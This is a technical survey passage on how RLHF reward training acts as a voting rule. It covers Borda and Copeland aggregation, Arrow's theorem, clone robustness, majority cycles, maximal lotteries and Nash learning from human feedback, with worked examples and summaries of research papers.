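**Majority labels** make reward training apply Copeland's rule instead of Borda. Copeland's rule ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in majority comparisons. Many developers reduce several labels on a pair to one majority label before training. In the proof, this replaces $p(a,b)$ with 1 if most annotators prefer $a$ and with 0 otherwise, so a response's total wins equal its number of majority victories. In the example, A has two, B has one and C has none, so A comes first.

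The scores now have no finite optimum, because A wins every comparison in the training data. The gaps between them depend on what stops their growth, such as a penalty or an early end to training. With the squared penalty above and λ = 0.1, A leads B and B leads C by 1.8 each. With λ = 0.01, both gaps are 3.4. The gaps are equal even though A beat B by only 3 to 2 and B beat C by 5 to 0, because majority labels don't record how close each vote was. A policy trained on these scores with β = 0.1 would produce A almost every time.

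**The sampling of rivals** also affects the result. If some responses appear more often than others, the theorem still holds, but a response's Borda score becomes its chance of beating a rival drawn at those frequencies. In the five-annotator example, B comes first if C makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses, and A comes first if C makes up less, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. Collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove this effect. The rivals usually come from a language model, so the winner depends partly on which responses that model tends to produce.

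Shirali and colleagues give an example in which raising one response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although those two were already almost tied. They also analysed a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as alternatives and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each. With equal sampling, the third answer on the scale won under Borda, though each group ranked it only second or third. A moderate change in the sampling changed the winner. People's predictions about their own purchases are a loose substitute for preferences between chatbot responses, but the example shows that the effect can arise from real opinions.

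### When one person labels each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can fail to select a Condorcet winner. They answer that developers rarely pay two people to label the same pair, and they assume that exactly one annotator picks the better response in every pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may form cycles.

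Under this assumption, they prove that reward training is Condorcet consistent, meaning it puts a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. They also prove pairwise majority consistency, meaning that if the majority comparisons form a consistent ranking, training returns that ranking. With one label per pair, every share is 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland orders are the same. Their proof sets the derivatives to zero. The resulting equations have no finite solution if one response wins every comparison, but adding a small penalty fixes this.

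However, the "majority" in this theorem is the one person who labelled the pair. Suppose we draw a separate annotator at random for each pair in the five-annotator example:

| Recorded labels | Probability | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C, B beats C | 36% | A |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 24% | Three-way tie |
| B beats A and C | 40% | B |

By the theorem, the fit always agrees with the recorded labels. But those labels make B the Condorcet winner more often than A, even though most of the population prefers A. If one annotator supplies all three labels by ranking the responses, as InstructGPT's contractors did, the fit copies that person's ranking, which puts A first 60% of the time and B first 40% of the time.

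A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If annotators are divided in the same way over thousands of similar prompts, and the model can't memorise each label, it will learn the average, in which A beats B 60% of the time, and will rank the responses in Borda order again. Xiao and colleagues therefore show only that training follows the labels it receives for each prompt. That is a much weaker result than following the majority of the population, and it doesn't go far towards explaining why RLHF works.

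They recommend a modified loss for data with several annotators per pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Copeland}}(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} \mathbf{1}\big[p(a,b) > \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\, \log \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the majority prefers $a$ and 0 otherwise, so this loss trains on majority labels. If every annotator ranks all responses, the loss satisfies both conditions above. It also puts a response first if more than half of annotators rank it first, and never ranks a response above one that everybody prefers to it.

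Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs significantly more annotators and data. A few extra labels may not be enough. In the earlier example of thousands of similar prompts, the recorded majority favours A over B with probability $q$, and favours A over C with the same probability. A's expected wins are $2q$ and B's are $2-q$, so A comes first only if $q$ exceeds two-thirds. With three randomly chosen annotators per pair, $q$ is 65% and B still comes first, but with five it rises to 68% and A comes first.

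### Losses designed to imitate voting rules

Developers could also change the rule by changing the shape of the loss. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design one loss to imitate Copeland's rule and another to imitate Kemeny's, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the annotators' pairwise choices. In the five-annotator example, A ≻ B ≻ C contradicts 4 of the 15 choices and the Borda order B ≻ A ≻ C contradicts 5, so Kemeny's rule also puts A first.

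Let $\Delta$ be the score of the first response in a pair minus that of the second, and let $\ell$ be 1 if the annotator chose the first and −1 otherwise. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Kemeny}} = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\ell\Delta}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Copeland}} = -\,\ell \tanh\!\Big[\kappa\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2.$$

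The constants $\tau$ and $\kappa$ control how sharply each curve bends. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong prediction, but the Kemeny loss levels off at 1. As $\tau$ shrinks, the Kemeny loss approaches a count of the labels that the ranking contradicts. An and colleagues prove that the best scores then give a Kemeny ranking, or the closest one that the reward model can represent.

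Their case for the Copeland loss is weaker. They prove that this loss gives the majority's choice the higher score when there is a single pair, but the Bradley–Terry loss does that too. They also prove that if the scores are already fixed, the average of the $\tanh$ term over a response's rivals approaches that response's wins minus its losses under those scores. Neither result shows that fitting all the pairs together ranks responses by Copeland's rule.

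In general, it doesn't. When the $\tanh$ curve is very sharp and the penalty is small, the loss is close to −1 for each label that the ranking matches and +1 for each label it contradicts. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the number of contradicted labels, which is Kemeny's rule again. With the 23 voters described earlier, each alternative wins one majority comparison, so Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie, but minimising this loss would give B ≻ C ≻ A. A large penalty instead keeps the gaps small, where the $\tanh$ curve is almost straight, so the scores follow the Borda order. In the five-annotator example, a developer who only meant to adjust the penalty could change the winner from A to B.

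An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate score for each alternative. The Copeland loss found the Copeland winner when the majority preferences were stable. This fits this analysis, because Copeland and Kemeny agree when majority preferences form a consistent ranking. The Kemeny loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did, and in simulations with hidden context it always chose the Condorcet winner when there was one.

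Bradley–Terry did poorly even on preferences generated from a single set of utilities. This is surprising because the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny orders agree when choice probabilities rise with the utility gap, as they usually do in such simulations. Some of its errors in this case may therefore come from sampling or optimisation rather than the voting rule. None of the experiments involved a language model or human annotators.

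## Which basic voting conditions does reward learning break, and can they be restored?

Changing the loss changes the voting rule that reward training applies, but no loss gives a rule that meets every condition people might want. Arrow's theorem, in its exact form, shows this for rules that turn the rankings of a finite number of voters, over three or more alternatives, into one collective ranking. It uses three conditions:

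- The rule gives a collective ranking, possibly with ties, for every combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter ranks one alternative above another, so does the collective ranking. This is unanimity, also called Pareto optimality.
- The collective order of two alternatives depends only on how each voter orders those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Any rule that meets all three conditions is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's strict preference between any two alternatives becomes the collective preference, whatever the other voters prefer.

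### Arrow's condition and Luce's

Reward training has no dictator, because the loss doesn't depend on who made each choice. If every response can take any score, training also works with any combination of rankings and respects unanimity, so by Arrow's theorem it must break the independence condition. In the five-annotator example, B comes first with 7 Borda points to A's 6. If the two annotators who rank B ≻ C ≻ A change their ranking to B ≻ A ≻ C, A wins by 8 points to 7, even though every annotator still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

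Luce's condition is often called independence of irrelevant alternatives, like Arrow's, but it concerns changes to the menu for a fixed population, while Arrow's concerns changes to people's rankings of a fixed list of alternatives. A fitted reward model meets Luce's condition both before and after the two annotators change their ranking, but refitting it after the change reverses the order of A and B.

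The theorem doesn't show that reward models usually give bad results. With two responses, majority voting meets all the conditions. The conflict can also disappear when people's preferences are restricted. For example, if responses differ only in length, and each annotator prefers either longer or shorter ones, an odd number of annotators can follow the majority. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the strength of each person's preferences, measured on a common scale, or methods that return a probability distribution instead of a ranking.

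### How training can overrule everyone

If everyone prefers one response to another, it has the higher Borda score, so training with free scores respects unanimity. But real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, and changing the score of one response changes the scores of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of known features:

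$$r(y) = \theta \cdot f(y).$$

The reward is a weighted sum of features, which corresponds to keeping a language model fixed and training only a final layer on top of it. Each annotator's utility is also a weighted sum of these features, with that annotator's own weights, so the model could represent any single annotator's utility exactly. The paper calls this setting linear social choice.

Reward learning can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. For example, suppose responses differ in length and detail. Four annotators like both qualities but give detail five times as much weight as length, while a fifth annotator dislikes both equally.

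| Response | Length | Detail | Value to each of the four | Value to the fifth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 7 | −3 | 2.11 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 1.66 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.45 |
| G | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.05 | −0.85 | 0.42 |

All five annotators prefer G to F, four because G has slightly more detail and the fifth because it is shorter. But fitting the Bradley–Terry loss to everyone's preferences over all six pairs gives length a weight of 0.45 and detail a weight of 1.20, which makes F's reward 0.03 higher than G's. More annotators in the same proportions would give the same result. At β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of producing F rather than G by 1.36.

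The mistake arises because the comparisons don't show how much the four care about detail. D differs from E only in length, and E differs from F only in detail, but both comparisons split 4 to 1. Without G, the fit would therefore give length and detail the same weight, 0.97. G ranks above F only if the weight on detail is more than four times the weight on length. Including G raises that ratio only to 2.6, because a higher ratio would fit the disputed comparisons worse.

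Each comparison affects the weights in proportion to the difference in features between its two responses. G and F differ by only 0.2 and 0.05, while D and F differ by 1 in both features. In the general proof, the two responses in the unanimous pair are so close that their comparison has a negligible effect, and the disputed comparisons determine the weights. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and nearly every other convex loss in practical use. The same examples violate pairwise majority consistency, so training can also fail to recover a consistent majority ranking.

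If G were 0.4 shorter than F and 0.1 more detailed, the fit would rank the two correctly. The fault therefore mainly affects unanimous preferences between responses with similar features. These preferences can still be important, because a wrong dose in a medical answer may barely change its features.

### A repair based on Copeland's rule

Training on majority labels instead of individual ones restores pairwise majority consistency, provided some set of weights can produce the majority ranking. It doesn't restore unanimity when rewards are linear. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that, in this setting, every rule that uses only the winner of each majority comparison can fail unanimity. Majority labels do respect unanimous preferences when each response can be scored freely.

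The paper's solution is **leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality**. This rule considers only feasible rankings, those that some set of weights can produce, and discards any that contradict a unanimous preference. It then fills the positions from the top, giving first place to the response with the most majority wins among those that can still come first. Second place goes to the response with the most wins among those that can come second given that choice, and so on. In the example, the four annotators' ranking D ≻ E ≻ G ≻ F is feasible and matches the majority on every pair, so the rule returns it.

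The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if a majority of annotators do, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. But it fails separability, which requires that if two groups of annotators would each get the same collective ranking, the combined group gets that ranking too. A linear version of Kemeny's rule satisfies separability but fails unanimity, and forcing it to satisfy unanimity makes it fail separability.

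To apply the rule, developers need to know which response wins each majority comparison and which preferences are unanimous. They could estimate this from samples, or fit weights to each annotator's choices and infer a full ranking. They must also solve many small optimisation problems. The number of problems grows with the square of the number of responses, and is on the order of 100 for ten responses and 100 million for 10,000. A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a real application is closer to the larger number.

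Another limitation is that the conditions concern only the order of the scores, and many sets of weights give the same order but very different gaps between scores. The trained policy depends on those gaps, so two reward models that both meet every condition could produce quite different chatbots. The paper contains no experiments, and its stated aim is to provide a way to compare methods rather than to outperform existing ones.

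### Larger models and better-spread comparisons

Replacing a weighted sum with a more flexible reward model isn't enough to restore basic voting conditions, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Unanimity and pairwise majority consistency can both fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the size of their parameters is suitably limited. Three annotators and two features are enough to produce these failures in both cases. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and transformers.

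The proof's constructions need more responses as the model grows. They use 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For a network with 100 hidden units, they use about 1.5 million, carefully placed so that the annotators disagree about every pair except one. Smaller examples may exist, but a model flexible enough to give every response in the data its own score would respect unanimity on those responses. The theorem therefore matters most when a model has to score far more responses than it can fit separately, as real reward models do.

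Hollender and Kraiczy also explain the failure using an example with only one annotator. If the total size of the weights is limited, the fit puts its weight on the feature that separates the most distant responses, and can misorder two that are close together. Disagreement among several annotators has a similar effect, because large score gaps would make the model assign very low probability to some of their choices.

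This explanation suggests that changing the data could restore unanimity. The researchers represent each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows point in every direction equally often and all have the same length, linear reward training satisfies unanimity, even for pairs that nobody compared. Covering all directions equally isn't enough if the lengths vary. The proof covers many convex losses, including Bradley–Terry, and requires at least two annotators with different tastes.

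Developers could equalise the lengths without collecting new data by dividing each feature difference by its length before calculating the loss. In the example with length and detail, this restores unanimity by putting G above F, as everyone wants. But the fitted weight on length becomes −0.08, so E now ranks above D, although four of the five annotators prefer D. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly even coverage.

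Some researchers doubt that training should always follow the majority. If 51% of annotators want one direction and 49% want another, the majority condition requires training to follow the 51% completely, and to switch completely if two percentage points change sides. A compromise may be better in such cases, but ignoring a unanimous preference is harder to justify.

However, large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous. The researchers think the condition is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Given two responses, a reward model that breaks the condition could give the lower score to the one that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful. The researchers report no experiments, so we don't know whether this happens in trained reward models.

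### Does a finer embedding make disagreement worse?

The features in a reward model usually come from an embedding, and two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what happens as the embedding distinguishes more responses. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer the first response in a pair, $\tilde p$ the average of $p$ over all pairs with the same two embeddings, and $\Delta r$ the difference between the two scores. The model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

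$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big].$$

The left-hand term, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as the same. The other term, the agreement cost, comes from preferences that the scores do not reproduce. A finer embedding reduces the embedding loss but can reveal majority cycles, which no set of scores can match.

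Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one. If the embedding merges two of them, every average share is 50%, and the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. If the embedding separates all three, the best fit gives them equal scores, and the excess loss is still 0.057, but all of it is agreement cost. The finer embedding moves the loss from one term to the other without making the predictions worse.

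More generally, if a finer embedding keeps every distinction in the coarser one, the model can ignore the new distinctions, so its best possible loss on the same data can't rise. Dong and colleagues nevertheless report that total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. Their experiments used simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The agreement cost rose with the dimension, as they predicted, but the rise in total loss needs another explanation, such as incomplete fitting. They didn't train the policy in the DPO version of the experiment.

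Their lower bound on the loss also requires each score gap to be no larger than the pair's own win rate implies. They call this condition mild, but the standard fit to the five annotators violates it. A beats C by 60 to 40, which allows a gap of at most 0.41, and the fitted gap is 1.24. The work therefore gives a useful way to separate two sources of error, but not a strong reason to prefer coarse embeddings.

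### Near-duplicate responses

In the five-annotator example, A would win if C, a slightly worse paraphrase of B, were not in the data. Voting theorists call B and C clones because every annotator ranks them next to each other. Under the Borda rule, adding or removing a clone can change the winner.

Halpern and colleagues explain why generated text contains many near-copies. For a given prompt, a language model puts most of its probability on a few kinds of answer, so repeated sampling produces the same answer with different wording, a different order of points or more padding. The number of versions in the data depends on sampling and filtering, and may have little to do with what people want. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find.

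Adding clones of a response can change the result even when annotators can't tell the clones apart, and the response that gains may not be the cloned one. Suppose K, L and M are three different kinds of answer. Of the annotators, 35% rank K ≻ L ≻ M, 25% rank K ≻ M ≻ L and 40% rank L ≻ M ≻ K. We then add M′, a near-copy of M, and annotators pick between M and M′ at random. The table shows each response's average win rate, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

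| Response | Without M′ | With M′, standard loss | With M′, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 56.7% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| L | 55.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| M | 38.3% | 41.3% | 38.3% |

K is the first choice of 60% of annotators, and it wins if M appears once. Adding M′, a copy of M, provides no new information about K or L, but the standard loss then ranks L first. This happens because L does better against M than K does, and the loss now counts that advantage twice.

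### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

The last column of the table uses a method from *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025). They call a training method **robust to approximate clones** if, for every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of one already in the data gives the two scores within $\delta$ of each other and changes no existing score by more than $\delta$. The definition assumes that the recorded win rates match those in the population before and after the addition.

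This condition is stricter than the usual one for voting rules, which only requires the winner to stay the same. The standard loss fails it. Even maximal lotteries, which exact copies don't affect, can change when someone adds a near-copy.

Procaccia and colleagues' solution is to give each response $a$ a weight $w(a)$. Imagine a space that contains all possible responses. The weight of $a$ is the share of this space that lies closer to $a$ than to any other response in the data. Near-copies divide a region between them, so each counts for less. The loss becomes

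$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} w(a)\,w(b)\,p(a,b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a w(a)\,r(a)^2.$$

Training with this loss ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, in which beating a response with many near-copies counts for less. In the table, K and L each have a weight of one third, and M and M′ share the remaining third.

Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1 and has responses at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. If we add a near-copy of the last response at (0.9, 1), the copy gets 39.5% and the original keeps only 2.5%. Together they have 42%, not much more than the original had alone. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 34% and 24%. As the copy moves closer to the original, the changes in the pair's combined weight and in the other two weights disappear.

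The researchers prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's utility changes smoothly across the space and choices follow Bradley–Terry. Annotators then split almost evenly between near-identical responses. The five annotators do not split this way, because they all prefer B to its paraphrase C. If A has half the weight and B and C have a quarter each, B still comes first, with a weighted win rate of 57.5% to A's 55%. A wins only if C's weight is below 20%. The method protects against copies that people can barely tell apart, but not necessarily against a paraphrase that everyone recognises as worse.

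The guarantee also depends on how developers measure similarity. The embedding has to place responses close together only when people would judge them alike. Otherwise, the method could treat two responses that give opposite advice in similar words as partly redundant. The choice of distance measure also matters, because it determines which response is nearest to each point in the space.

The reference space is the least obvious choice. In the geometric example, extending the square to the right until it is twice as wide, without moving any responses, raises the weight of the response at (1,0) from 25% to 37.5% and lowers the weight of the one at (0,0) from 37.5% to 18.75%. In an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, most points don't correspond to any sensible text, so it is hard to say which region the space should cover. Procaccia and colleagues describe the weighted loss as an approximation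 to what training would do if the data included every response in the space. The weighting replaces the influence of how the language model samples responses with a judgement about geometry, which developers can at least inspect.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) studies the same problem for combining benchmark tasks. It proposes a general way to construct alternative weights, which change smoothly and split importance among similar items.

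The clone failure also appeared in one experiment with text, which partly answers the objection that all these failures are worst cases built to break the method. Procaccia and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and to simulate three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. They built one dataset with extra near-copies and one without, and trained neural networks on the embeddings of the answers. Under the standard loss, answers about romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but answers about art came first once the near-copies were added. Under the weighted loss, the average rewards hardly changed. The researchers used a cube in the embedding space as the reference space for the weights, and they report similar results with other choices.

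The theorem assumes many comparisons of every pair of responses, but in this experiment each response appeared in only one comparison, which is closer to practice. The experiment still covers a single prompt, with simulated annotators and deliberately added copies. The researchers note that ordinary answers about Paris might not divide so neatly into topics, and that they haven't measured how common clones are in real data. They suggest grouping similar responses before training, so that each group has enough comparisons to estimate its win rates.

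## What should a model do when majority preferences form a cycle?

Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three responses. One group ranks a ≻ b ≻ c, another b ≻ c ≻ a, and the last c ≻ a ≻ b. Every annotator is consistent, but two-thirds prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. Whichever response a model gives, there is another response that two-thirds of annotators prefer.

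No set of scores can match these majorities, because a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a. As in the earlier two-to-one cycle, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. A random utility model can match the majorities by giving each of the three rankings a probability of one third.

With equal scores, reward training leaves the policy unchanged. In practice, small errors break the tie. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 comparisons of three colours, simulated from a population like this one. After RLHF, the model always answered green, although nothing in the preferences favoured it.

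### How likely cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no pair is tied, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there is no majority cycle. Without a cycle, some response beats all the others, so we can give it the top score, remove it and repeat. We only need to look for cycles of three, because any longer cycle implies one. If a beats b and b beats c in a longer cycle, either c beats a, which closes a cycle of three, or a beats c, and we can drop b and check the shorter cycle.

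Liu and colleagues repeatedly divided a population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. They also prove that with a fixed number of annotators (three or more), the chance of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

Suppose three annotators each rank the responses in a random order. Their majority preferences over a given three responses form a cycle only if their rankings of those responses are the three rotations of one order, which has a probability of 12 in 216, or 5.6%. Thirty responses contain ten separate sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least about 99.7%. The share of triples that form a cycle still averages 5.6%, however many responses there are.

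Liu and colleagues call completely random rankings a strong and often unrealistic assumption, and they extend the result to the more flexible case of rankings that follow the Plackett–Luce formula with weights between fixed limits. A population that follows Plackett–Luce has no majority cycles, so the cycles in the extended theorem come from asking only a few people. In the earlier example, A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and 73% of the population prefer A to B. The majority preferences of three annotators drawn from that population still form a cycle 1.1% of the time, and a larger sample would make this rarer.

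The theorem therefore shows that a small panel voting on very many responses will almost certainly produce a cycle, not that the population's preferences are cyclic. The model also leaves out tastes that apply across responses, such as an annotator's liking for blunt answers, and its limits give even the worst response some minimum chance of beating the best.

A cycle also matters less if some response beats everything in it. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them, by between 51% and 53%. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, and a model can produce it. But they also prove that such a winner becomes unlikely as responses are added. With three annotators, multiplying the number of responses by a hundred makes a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely, ignoring logarithmic factors. The same reservation about small panels applies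 here.

### Solving a maximal lottery by hand

If every single response loses to another, a model could choose among several at random. Write the majority margin of $y$ over $z$ as $M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$. A **maximal lottery** is a probability distribution $p$ over the responses such that

$$\sum_{y} p(y)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } z.$$

A response drawn from $p$ then wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any fixed rival, and therefore against a response drawn from any other distribution. Germain Kreweras published the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

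We can think of choosing a response as a game. Two players each pick a response in secret, a random annotator compares them, and the player whose response loses gives the other one point. The game is zero-sum, since one player's gain is the other's loss. It is also symmetric, so neither player can guarantee a gain. John von Neumann's minimax theorem therefore implies that some way of picking at random, called a maximal lottery, never loses on average, whatever the other player does.

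Suppose a beats b with 55%, b beats c with 60%, and c beats a with 65%. The margins are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. In a cycle of three, the lottery has to tie with every response:

- Against a: $-0.10\,p(b) + 0.30\,p(c) = 0$, so $p(b) = 3\,p(c)$.
- Against b: $0.10\,p(a) - 0.20\,p(c) = 0$, so $p(a) = 2\,p(c)$.

Since the probabilities add up to one, $p(a) = 1/3$, $p(b) = 1/2$ and $p(c) = 1/6$. In the table, we check the answer by multiplying each probability by the win rate against the rival.

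| Rival | From a | From b | From c | Lottery's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ⅓ × 50% | ½ × 45% | ⅙ × 65% | 50% |
| b | ⅓ × 55% | ½ × 50% | ⅙ × 40% | 50% |
| c | ⅓ × 35% | ½ × 60% | ⅙ × 50% | 50% |

In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the probabilities don't measure popularity. By Borda score, b and c tie at 52.5% and a is last at 45%, yet a gets twice the probability of c. More support for a can even lower its probability. If some annotators move a above b, so that a beats b with 60% instead of 55%, a's probability falls from 33% to 29%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, list this failure of monotonicity among the weaknesses of maximal lotteries.

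### Condorcet winners and copies

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it, because any distribution that sometimes picks another response would lose to the Condorcet winner on average. In the earlier example with five annotators, the lottery always picks A, although B has the highest Borda score.

Exact duplicates do no harm either. If we add a copy of c to the cycle above, c and its copy share c's probability of 1/6, and the other probabilities stay the same. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger property that covers copies that do no better than the original against any rival. The slightly worse paraphrase C in the five-annotator example is such a copy, so adding it doesn't affect A.

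But as Halpern and colleagues point out, a near-copy can change the result no matter how close it is to the original. Suppose 50.1% of annotators prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks A. Someone then rewords B slightly, and 50.1% prefer the new version to A and most prefer it to the old B. The lottery then always picks the new version, though hardly anyone has changed their mind about the substance.

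### Nash learning from human feedback

A linear program can find a maximal lottery when the list of responses is short. A language model can produce far too many responses for that, so training has to approximate the lottery instead. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to do this.

The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a random person prefers one to the other. It can represent cycles because it doesn't derive this probability from two separate scores. If the preference model is flexible enough and trained on enough data, its predictions also don't depend on which pairs developers sampled, unlike a reward model's scores.

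Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the chance that a response from policy $\pi$ beats one from policy $\pi'$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The two policies play against each other, with a penalty on each for moving away from the starting policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither policy can do better by changing while the other stays the same. Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such equilibrium. *Jackpot!* proves that without the penalties, the solution is a maximal lottery, even if some annotators are indifferent between responses, as long as they choose at random in those cases.

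To see what the penalty does, suppose the opponent already plays the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$. Its own penalty is then a constant, and what remains is the RLHF problem from before with the win rate against $\pi^*$ as the reward. The solution therefore satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)/\beta}.$$

When β is large, $\pi^*$ stays close to the starting policy, so the win rate in the exponent is close to a Borda score. A strong penalty thus brings back much of the rule that Nash learning was meant to replace. With the five annotators and a starting policy that gives all three responses equal probability, the equilibrium is:

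| β | A (Condorcet winner) | B (Borda winner) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

B stays ahead until β falls below about 0.43. Above that value, the policy produces C often enough that B's wins over C outweigh its losses to A.

### Training by self-play

The obvious way to find the equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy learns to beat its own current responses, but when preferences form a cycle, the policy can cycle too. A policy that mostly produces a learns to produce c, which beats a, then b, which beats c, and then a again. In standard methods, the average of all these policies still converges to the equilibrium, but keeping many past versions of a large language model takes a lot of storage.

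Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD. Each step makes responses more likely if they beat an opponent that blends the current policy with the starting policy. The blend is formed by multiplying powers of the two policies' probabilities. They prove that the latest policy converges (last-iterate convergence), so developers can discard the earlier ones. After $T$ steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. This bound is 0.008 after 1,000 steps at β = 1, but takes about 100,000 steps to reach the same value at β = 0.1. Getting close to the maximal lottery requires a small β, so it may be slow. The proof also assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately, which isn't true of a neural network.

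The original experiment, from 2023, trained models to summarise text. An AI judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, compared each Nash-trained model with one trained by RLHF:

| Weight of the starting policy in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0% (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| 100% (starting policy only) | 14.8% |

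The best version won about 60% of comparisons, but it was the best of several, and the uneven results around it suggest that differences of a few points don't mean much. Munos and colleagues say they didn't aim to show that either method is better. The comparison also depends on the quality of the reward and preference models, and they didn't tune each method's settings. The clearest result is that learning only to beat the starting policy works badly.

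### Results since 2023

Much of the later work is about convergence. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* cites algorithms from 2024 and 2025 with last-iterate guarantees, and *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) also describes one of the 2025 methods, Iterative Nash Policy Optimization, as having such a guarantee. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and Du (2025) removed the need for a KL penalty. They study optimistic multiplicative weights, in which each player adjusts its probabilities using a guess about the opponent's next move. After an initial phase, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

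Chen and colleagues' theorem requires an equilibrium in which every response has a positive probability. The cycle with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 meets this condition, but adding a Condorcet winner or a response that nearly everyone dislikes would violate it. A language model can produce many bad responses, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover realistic cases. They do report that experiments with neural policies supported the theory.

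The colour experiment in *Jackpot!* tested how such training affects a language model's answers, using Self-Play Preference Optimization, a relative of Nash-MD. On the cyclic population, where the RLHF-trained model always answered green, the model trained this way gave each colour about 33% of the time. When a majority preferred blue, it answered blue almost every time, whether or not the data included a third colour. So the method can reach the lottery with three one-word answers and simulated voters, but the experiment provides little evidence about long answers, where the preference model has to judge responses that nobody has compared.

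### Using lotteries to compare models

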